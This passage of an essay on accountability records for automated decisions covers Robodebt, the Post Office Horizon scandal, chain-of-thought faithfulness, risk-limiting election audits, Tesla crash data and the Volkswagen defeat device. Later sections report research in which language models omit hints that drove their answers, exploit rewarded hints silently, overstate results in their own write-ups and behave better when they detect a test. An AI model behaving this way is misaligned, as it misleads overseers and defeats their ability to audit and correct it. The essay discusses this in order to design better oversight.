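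Shifting the burden of proof to the agency changes who loses when evidence is missing. The agency would have to show that the household's income was above the limit in April. An average for October to March doesn't show that, so the household would win without seeing any log entries. Robodebt instead made people disprove their debts. English law has long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, which also tends to favor the agency.

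A right of appeal sends the decision to someone who can change it, and the law can require the agency to keep paying until that person rules. Shi and DiFranzo propose that the operator of an AI agent give each consequential action a reference number and name whoever reviews complaints. People who never used the agent, like the airline passenger, could use the number too.

A ban is the strongest measure, since it doesn't depend on anyone spotting a bad decision afterwards. The AI Act already prohibits a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring. A legislature could also forbid agencies from using averaged income as grounds for refusing a benefit.

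### Whether the alternatives can do without evidence

Defenders of records reply that all four remedies need evidence. Despite their worries, Chappidi and colleagues write that records can help determine liability and help people challenge the organisations that affect them.

The reply is strongest for liability. Let *s* be the share of wrongly refused households that manage to win compensation. Then:

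Average cost to the agency per unchecked claim = (1/50) × €2,000 × *s* = €40 × *s*

The hand checks cost €15 a claim, so they are cheaper only if *s* is above 37.5%. If one household in four wins, the agency pays out €10 a claim and saves money by continuing to skip the checks. Courts could make up for this by awarding more than €3,000 in each successful case. But if no household can prove anything, *s* is zero, and no award is large enough to make the checks the cheaper option.

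Shifting the burden of proof to the agency requires much less from the household, which might win with only the refusal letter. This gives the sceptics a good answer to the reply, because the law can decide who loses when evidence is missing without first obtaining that evidence. But an agency that has to justify every refusal has a strong reason to record more about its caseworkers, so this remedy could bring back the surveillance that sceptics dislike.

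An appeal needs only enough evidence to settle one case, which may be just a payslip. Appeals help other people only if the tribunal publishes its decisions, and it didn't publish the early decisions against Robodebt.

As for bans, Robodebt's averaging was already unlawful, and the government kept using it for almost three years after critics publicly explained its flaws. That supports the sceptics. But those critics hadn't seen the 2014 legal advice, which would have given them a much better chance of forcing the question into court.

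So the reply is right that every one of these remedies needs some evidence, but that doesn't justify recording everything. An agency could keep for years the few entries that the household's appeal depends on, without timing anybody's clicks.

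## Does the record show what happened?

An entry that an agency keeps for years helps the household only if it is accurate and somebody can find it. For about fifteen years, British courts convicted local postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting, largely because a computer system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Fujitsu supplied Horizon and kept its records. The Post Office, which brought most of the prosecutions, relied on Fujitsu to explain those records, and neither company had much reason to look for mistakes in them.

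Prosecutors charged more than 900 people. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, which summarises the first report of a public inquiry, puts the number at about 1,000. All but 50 to 60 were convicted, and about 236 went to prison.

### Balancing a branch

Sub-postmasters run post office branches under contract. More than 500 of them sued the Post Office, and in 2019 a High Court judge ruled on how Horizon, the branch accounting system, worked. *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) explains how a branch did its accounts. Horizon recorded every sale and payment and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. Every four or five weeks, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock and typed in the figures.

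If the branch was less than £150 short, the sub-postmaster had to put their own money in the till. For larger amounts they could pay at once or "settle centrally", which meant asking the Post Office for time to pay. They couldn't open for the next period until they completed the accounts on Horizon's figures. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and its chief architect told the court that this was deliberate. A sub-postmaster could ring a helpline, but the system didn't record that they disagreed.

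The accounts appeared to show that sub-postmasters had accepted debts that many of them disputed. Fraser thought nobody could criticise them for "accepting" an entry when they had no choice.

Some of the debts came from bugs. *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) describes a branch that in 2010 returned 137 £5 savings stamps that the Post Office had withdrawn. The button for removing them from stock had already disappeared, so Horizon showed a shortfall of £685. The sub-postmaster paid it and the Post Office refunded the money. A bug then put the stamps back into the accounts twice, and the branch appeared to be £1,370 short. A Post Office employee knew of about eight branches with similar problems.

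At the trial, the Post Office's barrister suggested that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to have a Horizon bug cause a loss in their branch. Fraser disagreed. Even if the comparison had been true, it would have been a poor guide to guilt. Horizon handled about six million transactions a day, so an error rate of one in ten million would have meant about four errors a week, or more than 3,000 over fifteen years. A criminal court only sees branches that already have a shortfall, so it needs to know how often errors cause shortfalls compared with how often theft does. Fujitsu didn't keep full records of how many bugs it found, so nobody could work this out.

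### From the counter to the courtroom

The older version of Horizon, in use until 2010, mostly worked offline. A transaction reached a court in four steps.

1. The counter in the branch saved the transaction on its own disk and copied it to another counter or, in a branch with only one counter, to a second disk.
2. From time to time, the counter sent copies to Fujitsu's central servers.
3. A program copied the servers' data into text files. Fujitsu stored these in an audit archive and "sealed" each file with a hash, so that later changes would show.
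4. When the Post Office sent an audit record query, or ARQ, Fujitsu's staff searched the archive, chose fields such as the user, time, product and value, and exported them to a spreadsheet.

The fourth step often didn't happen. The Post Office usually relied on its own management systems, which held copies of branch transactions. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each ARQ request above an annual allowance, and some of the Post Office's documents suggest that the charge discouraged people from making requests.

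In October 2012 a customer at the Post Office's Lepton branch paid a £76.09 telephone bill with an £80 withdrawal and took £3.91 in change. The Post Office's management data recorded the payment as reversed by the sub-postmaster, so the Post Office charged him £76.09. He paid, but denied reversing anything and hired a forensic accountant, which most people wouldn't do over £76. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, then checked the audit data and found that the sub-postmaster was right.

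Even Fraser, the judge who found against the Post Office, seems to have trusted the audit archive too much. He saw no good reason not to consult the audit data in a serious dispute, and described it as complete and accurate, down to the keys that people pressed in the branch. But Anne Chambers, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that ARQ data didn't contain every keystroke because Horizon had never captured them all.

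Fujitsu has since admitted to other gaps. Its contract required an audit trail that nobody could alter or delete. In *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, Patterson (2023) says staff discovered in May 2001 that six days of data from August 2000 were missing. They couldn't read the tape at one data centre, and a courier then lost it on the way to another Fujitsu office. The copy at the other data centre was also faulty. Old backups eventually reduced the gap to less than a day.

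Fujitsu later said it was slow to tell the Post Office about the lost data partly because it was trying to recover it "without raising undue concern". In 2002 a Post Office manager wrote back that the loss compromised the Post Office's ability to vouch for its finances. The two companies settled for £150,000. The Post Office therefore knew by 2002 that the archive could fail, but it continued to prosecute people for years afterwards.

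In 2003 Fujitsu staff left data out of their answers to four requests about two branches. For one of those branches, a Fujitsu analyst had already made a witness statement about the data. Fujitsu has found records of about 2,400 requests since November 2002, but says it hasn't been possible to check every answer. It also says it can't confirm that ARQ data alone was enough for a sub-postmaster to tell whether Horizon was working.

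Much of the evidence no longer exists. Fujitsu originally kept audit data for 18 months, extended this to seven years in 2004, and stopped deleting it in 2014. The archive therefore goes back only to about June 2007. The Post Office sued one sub-postmaster, Lee Castleton, over shortfalls from early 2004, and nobody can now check his branch's archived data for that period.

### Entries the branch didn't make

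Richard Roll worked in Fujitsu's support centre in Horizon's early years. He told the High Court that staff there could remotely insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses said this was impossible. The Post Office's technical expert, Robert Worden, reported that he had "established" that Roll couldn't have done it.

Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu's witnesses accepted that Roll was right. Horizon's chief architect confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the sub-postmaster had made it. Worden still didn't change his opinion, and Fraser criticised him severely for taking sides on a question of fact. This is also a warning about independent examiners, because Worden had relied heavily on information from Jenkins. Jenkins gave no witness statement, so the sub-postmasters' lawyers couldn't question him.

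Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. Its staff used one powerful type of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once a working day. Nobody could establish what they had done each time. Fujitsu had no logs of its most privileged users before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs showed only when those users had signed on and off, which was less detail than Horizon recorded for an ordinary sale.

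These insertions weren't necessarily dishonest, since support staff often needed to repair data. But a sub-postmaster accused of theft couldn't show that an entry had come from Fujitsu, and sealing the archive didn't help, because it preserved any false entries along with the true ones. Some people inside Fujitsu may not have realised that sub-postmasters couldn't identify these entries. Jenkins, who had given evidence in Post Office prosecutions, told the inquiry he had thought sub-postmasters would be able to see any remote access (Mucklejohn, 2024, *Ex-Fujitsu engineer denies knowing ‘gory details’ of Horizon remote access*).

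### Thirteen missing transactions

In 2023, while the inquiry was examining Fujitsu's audit data, the company supplied an incomplete record for a case in the Court of Appeal. The former sub-postmaster of the Apex Corner branch was appealing, and the Post Office asked Fujitsu for the branch's data from 2008, which it sent in spreadsheets on 4 September. The former sub-postmaster produced a report from the branch, dated 10 April 2008, listing 13 transactions that were missing from the spreadsheets.

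Two Fujitsu employees then worked out what had happened. Simpkins (2023), in *Third Witness Statement of John Graeme Simpkins*, gives the following sequence.

- On 13 March 2008, Apex Corner's only counter lost its network connection. It continued to save transactions on its two disks.
- On 20 March, an engineer replaced the counter but forgot to move the second disk to the new machine. Nearly 8,000 messages, including 1,964 about transactions, had never reached the central servers.
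- On 28 March, the disk arrived at Fujitsu's support centre.
- On 4 April, support staff inserted the missing transactions remotely. The new counter had begun reusing the old identifying numbers, so they labelled the entries as coming from "counter 11", which didn't exist.

This repaired the branch's accounts, but each transaction now had a March date, when it took place, and an April date, when its file entered the archive. *Second Witness Statement of Gerald Barnes* (Barnes, 2023) explains why the searches missed these transactions.

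| Search | Archive files it opened | Transactions it kept | Why it missed the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | Sealed from 1 March to 2 April | Dated March | Fujitsu sealed their file on 4 April |
| April 2008 | Sealed in April | Dated April | They took place in March |

Each search was reasonable on its own, but together they missed anything that reached the archive more than a couple of days after the end of its month. The software also checked for breaks in message numbering but raised no alarm, presumably because the new counter had reused the missing numbers. Fujitsu's solution was to make each search cover three months of files.

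The 13 transactions were in the archive all along, and nobody had tampered with anything. The extract was wrong because of a search method that Fujitsu had used since about 2010. Simpkins knew of no other such case but accepted that there might be some. For security, Fujitsu didn't let the support staff who had inserted the transactions see the audit archive, and Barnes, who worked on the archive, had little experience of the older Horizon. That separation makes tampering harder, but also meant that few people understood the whole route from counter to spreadsheet. Fujitsu investigated only because a sub-postmaster had a piece of paper from fifteen years earlier.

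### Who could see what

| Who | What they could see | What they couldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-postmaster | Branch reports, and transaction logs for 42 days (later 60), which could print out as a very long till roll | The central systems, known bugs, and whether an entry came from Fujitsu |
| Post Office | Copies of transactions in its management systems, and audit data if it asked for it | The cause of a fault, unless Fujitsu diagnosed it |
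| Fujitsu | All the transactions, the audit archive and its own fault records | Much of what its own privileged users had done |
| Criminal courts | Whatever the prosecution and defence produced, sometimes including an ARQ spreadsheet | Most of Fujitsu's fault records |
| The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne | Thousands of fault records, once the Post Office had disclosed them for the 2019 trial | About 5,000 more, which Fujitsu produced after the trial |

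The fault records turned out to matter most, though the Post Office had portrayed them as unimportant. Fujitsu's support staff opened a ticket, called a PEAK, for each problem that a branch reported, and described recurring problems in separate notes called KELs. Coyne and his team went through about 7,500 of these records. Worden started from Horizon's overall design and looked at a far smaller sample.

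In one ticket from February 2006, Chambers wrote that a problem had been around for years and affected several sites most weeks. In others, staff blamed the user even though an engineer or a Post Office auditor had watched the fault happen. Fraser considered these records a very good way to get at the truth, because people had written them for their colleagues without thinking about a court.

The official audit trail contributed less to the result than the informal notes of the people who maintained the system. Roll's evidence was just as important, since without it Fujitsu might never have admitted that it could alter branch accounts. The notes and Roll's evidence both came from inside Fujitsu, and bringing them together took a large and expensive lawsuit. A sub-postmaster facing trial alone in 2005 wouldn't have known that PEAKs existed.

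In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. In 2024, a few months after a television drama about the scandal, Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute. The inquiry's first report, in July 2025, concluded that Post Office managers kept up a "fiction" that Horizon's data was accurate when they should have realised the system had faults, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. The report left who was at fault to a later volume.

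The criminal investigation into the Post Office is still going on. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reported in May 2026 that the police had 53 people of interest and had formally interviewed 13. The police hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that this could take up to five years longer unless they nearly doubled their team of 111.

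### The presumption that the computer was right

English law helps explain why the criminal courts accepted Horizon's figures for so long. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party that wanted to use a computer record as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault wouldn't have affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended abolishing the requirement. It thought most computer errors were either obvious or came from someone typing in the wrong data.

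Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon in its branches. The courts went back to an older rule, under which they presume that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

A defendant can challenge the presumption that a computer was working correctly by producing evidence of a fault. In the Horizon cases, that evidence was in Fujitsu's tickets, and the system didn't alert sub-postmasters to its bugs. Defendants needed grounds for a challenge before they could get the records that would supply those grounds, and many could say only that they hadn't taken the money.

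Bringing back section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 might not have helped the subpostmasters much. A prosecutor could often satisfy it with a statement from someone familiar with the computer, and Fujitsu's employees were willing to provide one for Horizon. A better rule would specify what a system's owner must disclose. *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (Marshall et al., 2021) suggested that anyone relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known bugs, its audits and security standards, and how its operators managed errors and changes. Under that rule, a court might have seen some of the PEAKs, Fujitsu's records of reported faults, in the first contested Horizon case.

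The main objection is that computer evidence is now part of almost every criminal trial, so making prosecutors prove the reliability of every phone and camera would lengthen trials and give guilty defendants a way to delay them. When the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, it suggested leaving routine material, such as text messages and photographs, out of any new rule. That seems sensible, because few people are convicted on the basis of a camera showing something that didn't happen.

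Reform has been slow. The presumption was still in force when the House of Lords debated it in March 2026, fourteen months after the call for evidence opened. By then, sub-postmasters had spent more than two decades trying to show that the computer could be wrong.

### When a model writes the record

The presumption also fits AI models badly, because a language model can work as its developer intended and still produce a false account of what it did. Many models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If the benefits agency used such a model to assess claims, the tribunal might receive the chain of thought as the reason for a refusal.

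*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines when a model's written reasoning can be trusted as a record. The reasoning is faithful if the information in the request affects the answer through the written steps rather than directly. An examiner can test this by changing a step, for example from "the income is above the limit" to "the income is below the limit". If the model still refuses the claim, the written reason probably didn't cause the refusal.

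Another test is to add a hint to the request and check whether the model's chain of thought mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark from a supposed professor or an answer hidden in the data attached to the question. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

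The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint led to a wrong answer that still earned a reward. The models learned to use the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. A long explanation was not necessarily an honest one, since chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

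Both models are old now, but later work describes the same problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research from the same year that found reasoning can be "performative", meaning that a model keeps writing steps long after it has settled on an answer. In the household's case, the tribunal might read a careful weighing of the evidence that had no effect on the result.

Hints may make models look worse than they are, though, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without needing to work anything out or write anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. For example, a model that had to average six months of wages would probably have to write out the sum, which an examiner could check, but it could be influenced by one hostile word in a caseworker's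 note without writing anything about it. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be most reliable for long calculations and plans, and least reliable for the sort of subtle bias that people most often want to find.

Which text the agency keeps also matters. Many systems show users a polished answer and hide the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which the hidden reasoning seemed more faithful than the visible output, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the difference. An agency that saved only the final explanation could be discarding the more faithful record.

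### What silence is worth

Suppose the caseworker described the applicant as "evasive" in a note on the household's file, and the model's reasoning covers only income. The agency argues that the note can't have affected the decision, because the model never mentioned it. The hint experiment gives a rough idea of how strong this argument is.

Say the tribunal starts with a 50% suspicion that the note affected the result. If it did, the reasoning would mention it 25% of the time, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and leave it out 75% of the time. If it didn't, assume that the reasoning would never mention it. Then:

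P(the note mattered, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%

The model's silence reduces the suspicion only from 50% to 43%, or to 38% with DeepSeek R1's figure. Silence would reduce it to about 5% only if the reasoning mentioned such influences 95% of the time. These rates come from quiz questions, so a tribunal shouldn't apply them directly to benefit claims, but an agency that relies on a model's silence should have measured the rate for its own system.

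If the reasoning does mention the note, that is much stronger evidence, but not proof, because a model may mention something that had no effect on its answer. In either case, the tribunal can run a better test by having somebody delete the word "evasive", run both versions of the file many times and compare the refusal rates. The written reasoning can help the tribunal choose what to delete.

Models also write reports on their own work, and these can be wrong. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments and asked them to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models achieved more of the improvement,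 though they already knew of the human method.

Epoch AI could tell because it had a human result to compare with the models' work. A regulator reading a model's report on its own safety tests, or a manager reading one on a year of benefit decisions, may have no such result. They can still ask for the raw results and recalculate the main figure. If the operator kept only the write-up, the regulator or manager has no more reason to believe it than a court had to believe Fujitsu's assurances that Horizon was working.

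## Is a second record, outside the system, needed?

The former sub-postmaster of Apex Corner could show that Fujitsu's spreadsheets were incomplete only because a printout from the branch had survived for fifteen years. Some engineers think nobody should have to rely on such luck. They argue that a system can't be the only source of evidence about its own behavior, so there should be a second, independent record. The argument mostly holds for voting machines, cars and diesel engines, though in one of the best-known cases the second record came from the system itself.

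### Paper ballots

A bank customer who doubts a statement can compare it with their receipts. Voters don't get receipts showing how they voted, because anyone buying votes or coercing voters could demand to see them. On a paperless touch-screen machine, the only record of the vote is in the machine's memory. If a candidate disputes the result, officials can only retrieve the same numbers from the machine again.

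Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an undetected change or error in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. The software may still go wrong, as long as the error leaves evidence that a person could find.

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, developed the idea further in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008). He imagines an adversary who can secretly replace any of the software. If the adversary could change who wins without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. Rivest accepts that voting software may well be correct, but he thinks it is effectively impossible to convince a doubtful loser that it is on an election office's budget. He would therefore rather check the election result than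 the machine.

Paper ballots that voters mark by hand and feed into a scanner meet Rivest's standard. A faulty scanner might give one candidate's votes to another, but a hand count of the original ballots would still find the right winner. Rivest calls such a system strongly software-independent because officials can correct the result without holding the election again. With a weakly software-independent system, officials can detect the error but cannot correct it. Some cryptographic systems also meet his standard, including ones that give voters a coded receipt to check that the machine recorded their vote correctly, without revealing the vote to anyone else.

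The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) reports that 69% of American voters use hand-marked paper ballots, 27% use machines that mark a ballot for them, and 4% use paperless machines.

Machine-marked ballots are weaker evidence because they help only if voters read them. Suppose a faulty machine misprints 1,000 ballots and one in twenty affected voters notices. Officials would receive 50 complaints and would have to tell them apart from complaints by people who had pressed the wrong button. If nobody corrected the other 950 ballots, even a full hand count would include the misprinted votes.

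Georgia's touch screens print a voter's choices as text next to a QR code, and the scanner counts the code, which voters can't read. CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) reports that an audit of November's election found discrepancies on 204 of 4.2 million ballots, about one in 20,000. Only 14 of those were ballots that the machines had printed for in-person voters. The machines seem to have worked, but the auditors found the discrepancies in images of the ballots, which software also makes. A state law will end the official use of QR codes for counting in January 2027.

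### Why 600 ballots can be enough

Paper ballots are a check on an election only if someone reads them. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the sample doesn't provide that evidence, they count every ballot, and that count decides the result.

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that an audit will stop short of a full count when the reported winner actually lost. With a 5% risk limit, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong result.

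The simplest version, called a ballot-polling audit, needs only the paper ballots and the name of the reported winner. Suppose officials report a win by 55% to 45%. The auditors keep a score, which starts at 1.

1. They draw a ballot at random.
2. If it is for the reported winner, they multiply the score by 1.1. If it is for the loser, they multiply it by 0.9.
3. They stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% risk limit. Otherwise they draw another ballot.

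If the election was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to raise or lower the score by a tenth, so the expected score stays at 1 however many ballots the auditors draw. A score that behaves like this has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is even smaller.

If the reported result is right, 600 ballots will typically include about 330 for the winner and 270 for the loser:

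1.1^330 × 0.9^270 ≈ 20.2

That is just enough to stop. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, give a general formula, in which α is the risk limit and *m* is the margin:

Average number of ballots ≈ 2 × ln(1/α) / *m*²

For this election, 2 × ln(20) / 0.1² is about 599. The margin is squared because, in a closer race, the winner's ballots outnumber the loser's by less and each ballot also changes the score by less.

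The number of voters doesn't appear in the formula. A ballot drawn at random has a 55% chance of being for the winner whether the electorate is a city or a large country, so it provides the same evidence in both. The last three columns below show roughly how many ballots auditors would need for a 90% chance of finishing the audit with the first sample. These figures are the sampling rates Ottoboni and colleagues found in simulations, multiplied by the number of ballots cast.

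| Margin | Average from the formula | 100,000 ballots cast | 1 million cast | 10 million cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 599 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 points | 2,397 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 2 points | 14,979 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 42,000 |
| 1 point | 59,915 | 62,000 | 142,000 | 166,000 |

The size of the electorate matters only when the sample would be a large share of it. With a 1-point margin and 100,000 ballots, auditors would have to read most of the ballots, so they might as well count them all.

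Texas began its first audit of this kind in November 2026, after five years of pilots. The audit included the Senate race, which the Democrat James Talarico won by 12 points, according to Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) reports about 10 million ballots. For a 12-point margin and a 5% risk limit, the formula gives an average sample of about 416 ballots.

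Officials rolled ten-sided dice on a live stream to choose which ballots to audit. The Texas Secretary of State's *Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2026) explains the rest of the procedure. A random number generator picks ballots from an inventory that each county has prepared. Staff find those ballots, read them by hand, and draw more if the risk is still too high. Nobody can predict the public dice rolls, and anyone can later use them to check that officials drew the right ballots.

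Some conservative commentators criticized the audit. Radcliffe quotes Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, who called it "worse than useless" because it examines only a fraction of the votes. Mathematically, however, a fraction can be enough. Joe Oltmann, a podcaster who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, wanted officials to publish every record of who had handled the ballots. He has a point, since Lindeman and Stark themselves warn that an audit might be "mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost any ballots.

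Auditors can check fewer ballots if the voting system reports how it read each one, because they can compare its readings with the paper ballot by ballot. With a 10-point margin and a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's rule lets them stop after 48 ballots if every reading matches, whereas ballot polling would take about 460 on average. If one of those readings gave the winner a vote that belonged to the loser, they must check 70 more.

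Sampling helps less with benefit refusals than with elections, because an election has one result for everybody, while the agency decides each household's case separately.

### The data from a crashed Tesla

*Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) describes a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. Dillon Angulo and Naibel Benavides had stopped by the road to look at the stars. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, switched on. He dropped a phone and looked away from the road, and the car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which spun into Benavides and killed her. Angulo was badly hurt. He and Benavides's family sued Tesla.

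According to Electrek (2025), the car combined its video and sensor data into one file within about three minutes of the crash, sent the file to Tesla and deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla told them it didn't exist.

But deleting a file often removes only the computer's pointer to it, and the contents survive until something overwrites them. The plaintiffs had a forensic copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer, and they asked a hacker known as greentheonly to search it. Within minutes, he found the data and a confirmation that Tesla had received the file moments after the crash, according to a Washington Post account quoted by FlowingData (2025). Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' accident reconstruction expert, testified that Tesla had the data all along.

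PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* notes that Tesla's cars routinely uploaded crash data and then marked their own copies for deletion, so the deletion wasn't aimed at this case. The recovered files prove that the data reached Tesla, but not whether its staff hid it or failed to look for it properly.

The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Autopilot had detected the Tahoe and failed to warn McGee, according to Fortune (2025). Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) adds that the car detected that it was leaving the area where it could drive, but gave no alert and didn't apply its emergency brakes. Tesla denied nearly all the allegations and pointed out that its manuals tell drivers to be ready to take over at all times.

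Angulo and the family also turned down what they called "a lot of money" to settle confidentially. They wanted the public to know about Tesla's conduct, including the fight over the data, according to The Spokesman-Review.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against it. The jury also heard evidence that Tesla had misled drivers about Autopilot's safety, so it is hard to say how much the recovered data contributed to the verdict. But without the data, the plaintiffs would have found it much harder to show what the car had detected.

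Tesla has appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to cancel the award or cap punitive damages at three times the compensation, about $129 million (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). The plaintiffs defended the verdict in September (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to overturn it and blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

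This case doesn't quite support the claim that the second record must come from outside the system. The car's software produced both copies, so if it had recorded the wrong speed, both would have had the same error. The plaintiffs benefited because one copy was outside Tesla's control, though they needed unusual help to read it. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman describes a memory card behind the dashboard that can hold data going back to the car's purchase. He says the data is in a proprietary format that is "super painful" to extract.

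### How aviation handles the same problem

Airliners must carry recorders that store cockpit sound and flight data, such as speed and altitude. The recorders are part of the aircraft, so they aren't outside the system, but they have protective cases meant to survive a crash. After an accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, takes the recorders and reads them in its own laboratory. The airline and the manufacturer can help interpret the data, but they don't have sole control of it, so a bereaved family doesn't have to find a hacker to recover it.

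The NTSB investigates some car crashes too, and its findings can help a manufacturer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver whose Tesla hit a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot. The public has more reason to believe this account from the NTSB than from Tesla.

Mandatory recorders still leave gaps. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for repairs and put it back without its four bolts. Boeing had no record of the removal, and a recorder on the plane couldn't have captured it.

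### A test that the car could detect

A separate measurement is essential when a system behaves differently while someone is examining it. Regulators tested Volkswagen's diesel cars on laboratory rollers, running each car through a set sequence of speeds. The engineering institution IMechE explains that this sequence was public and never changed, which made it easy for software to identify.

In a September 2015 notice, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that Volkswagen's software contained a "switch" that sensed when the car was being tested, Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* reports. The switch used signals such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The cars turned on their full pollution controls only during the test. In normal driving they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide, according to Chemistry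 World's *Car firm dodged nitrogen oxide pollution limits using software that detected testing*.

The study that exposed this was meant to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, not to find fraud. Because American standards were stricter, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure cars on the road. They tested three vehicles on the road and in the laboratory between March and May 2013, according to a timeline by their research centre, CAFEE (2019). John German, who commissioned the work, thought a car was malfunctioning. The researchers suspected their own equipment and kept recalibrating it, as the University of Michigan recounts, but got the same results.

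Road measurements vary more than laboratory ones because traffic, hills and weather all affect them. Those conditions might have explained a small difference, but they could not easily explain one this large. Even so, Volkswagen's engineers did not admit using the software until 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the researchers submitted their report.

A team led by the computer scientist Kirill Levchenko later spent a year investigating the software. They found copies of the code on Volkswagen's own maintenance website and on forums for car enthusiasts. Outsiders could therefore have obtained the code, but they discovered that something was wrong through a road test. If they had repeated the laboratory test, the cars would have passed again.

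### AI models under test

In 2008, Rivest described a similar weakness in tests of voting machines. Officials can test a machine on election day by casting votes whose totals they already know. But malicious software could count correctly throughout the test if the people casting those votes gave it a secret signal. An AI model may not need a signal, because research published in 2025 found that leading language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they appear to have noticed a test.

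Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran. A language model might learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because tests often contain invented names, unusually neat files and tempting opportunities to misbehave. So an examiner who finds no instruction to cheat in the code or the company's emails still can't assume that the model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests.

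An examiner can make a test harder to detect by using real past files. This works fairly well when a model only reads a claim and returns an answer. The method is harder to use with an AI agent, which might check a simulated mailbox and find that nobody has replied for a week.

An examiner could do the equivalent of a road test by checking the model's decisions in actual use against records that the model doesn't control. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 3% of 1,000 test claims, and employers' records show that it wrongly refused 9% of 1,000 real ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2 percentage points. The real claims might have been harder, so the examiner should first check her own methods, as the emissions researchers did. But the test results alone could not have revealed the difference.

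### What could serve as the second record

Most benefit refusals and many of an AI agent's actions already leave evidence somewhere else.

| Event | Possible second record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agency refuses a household | The letter, with a signed receipt; payslips from the old job | The waiver that suspended the hand checks |
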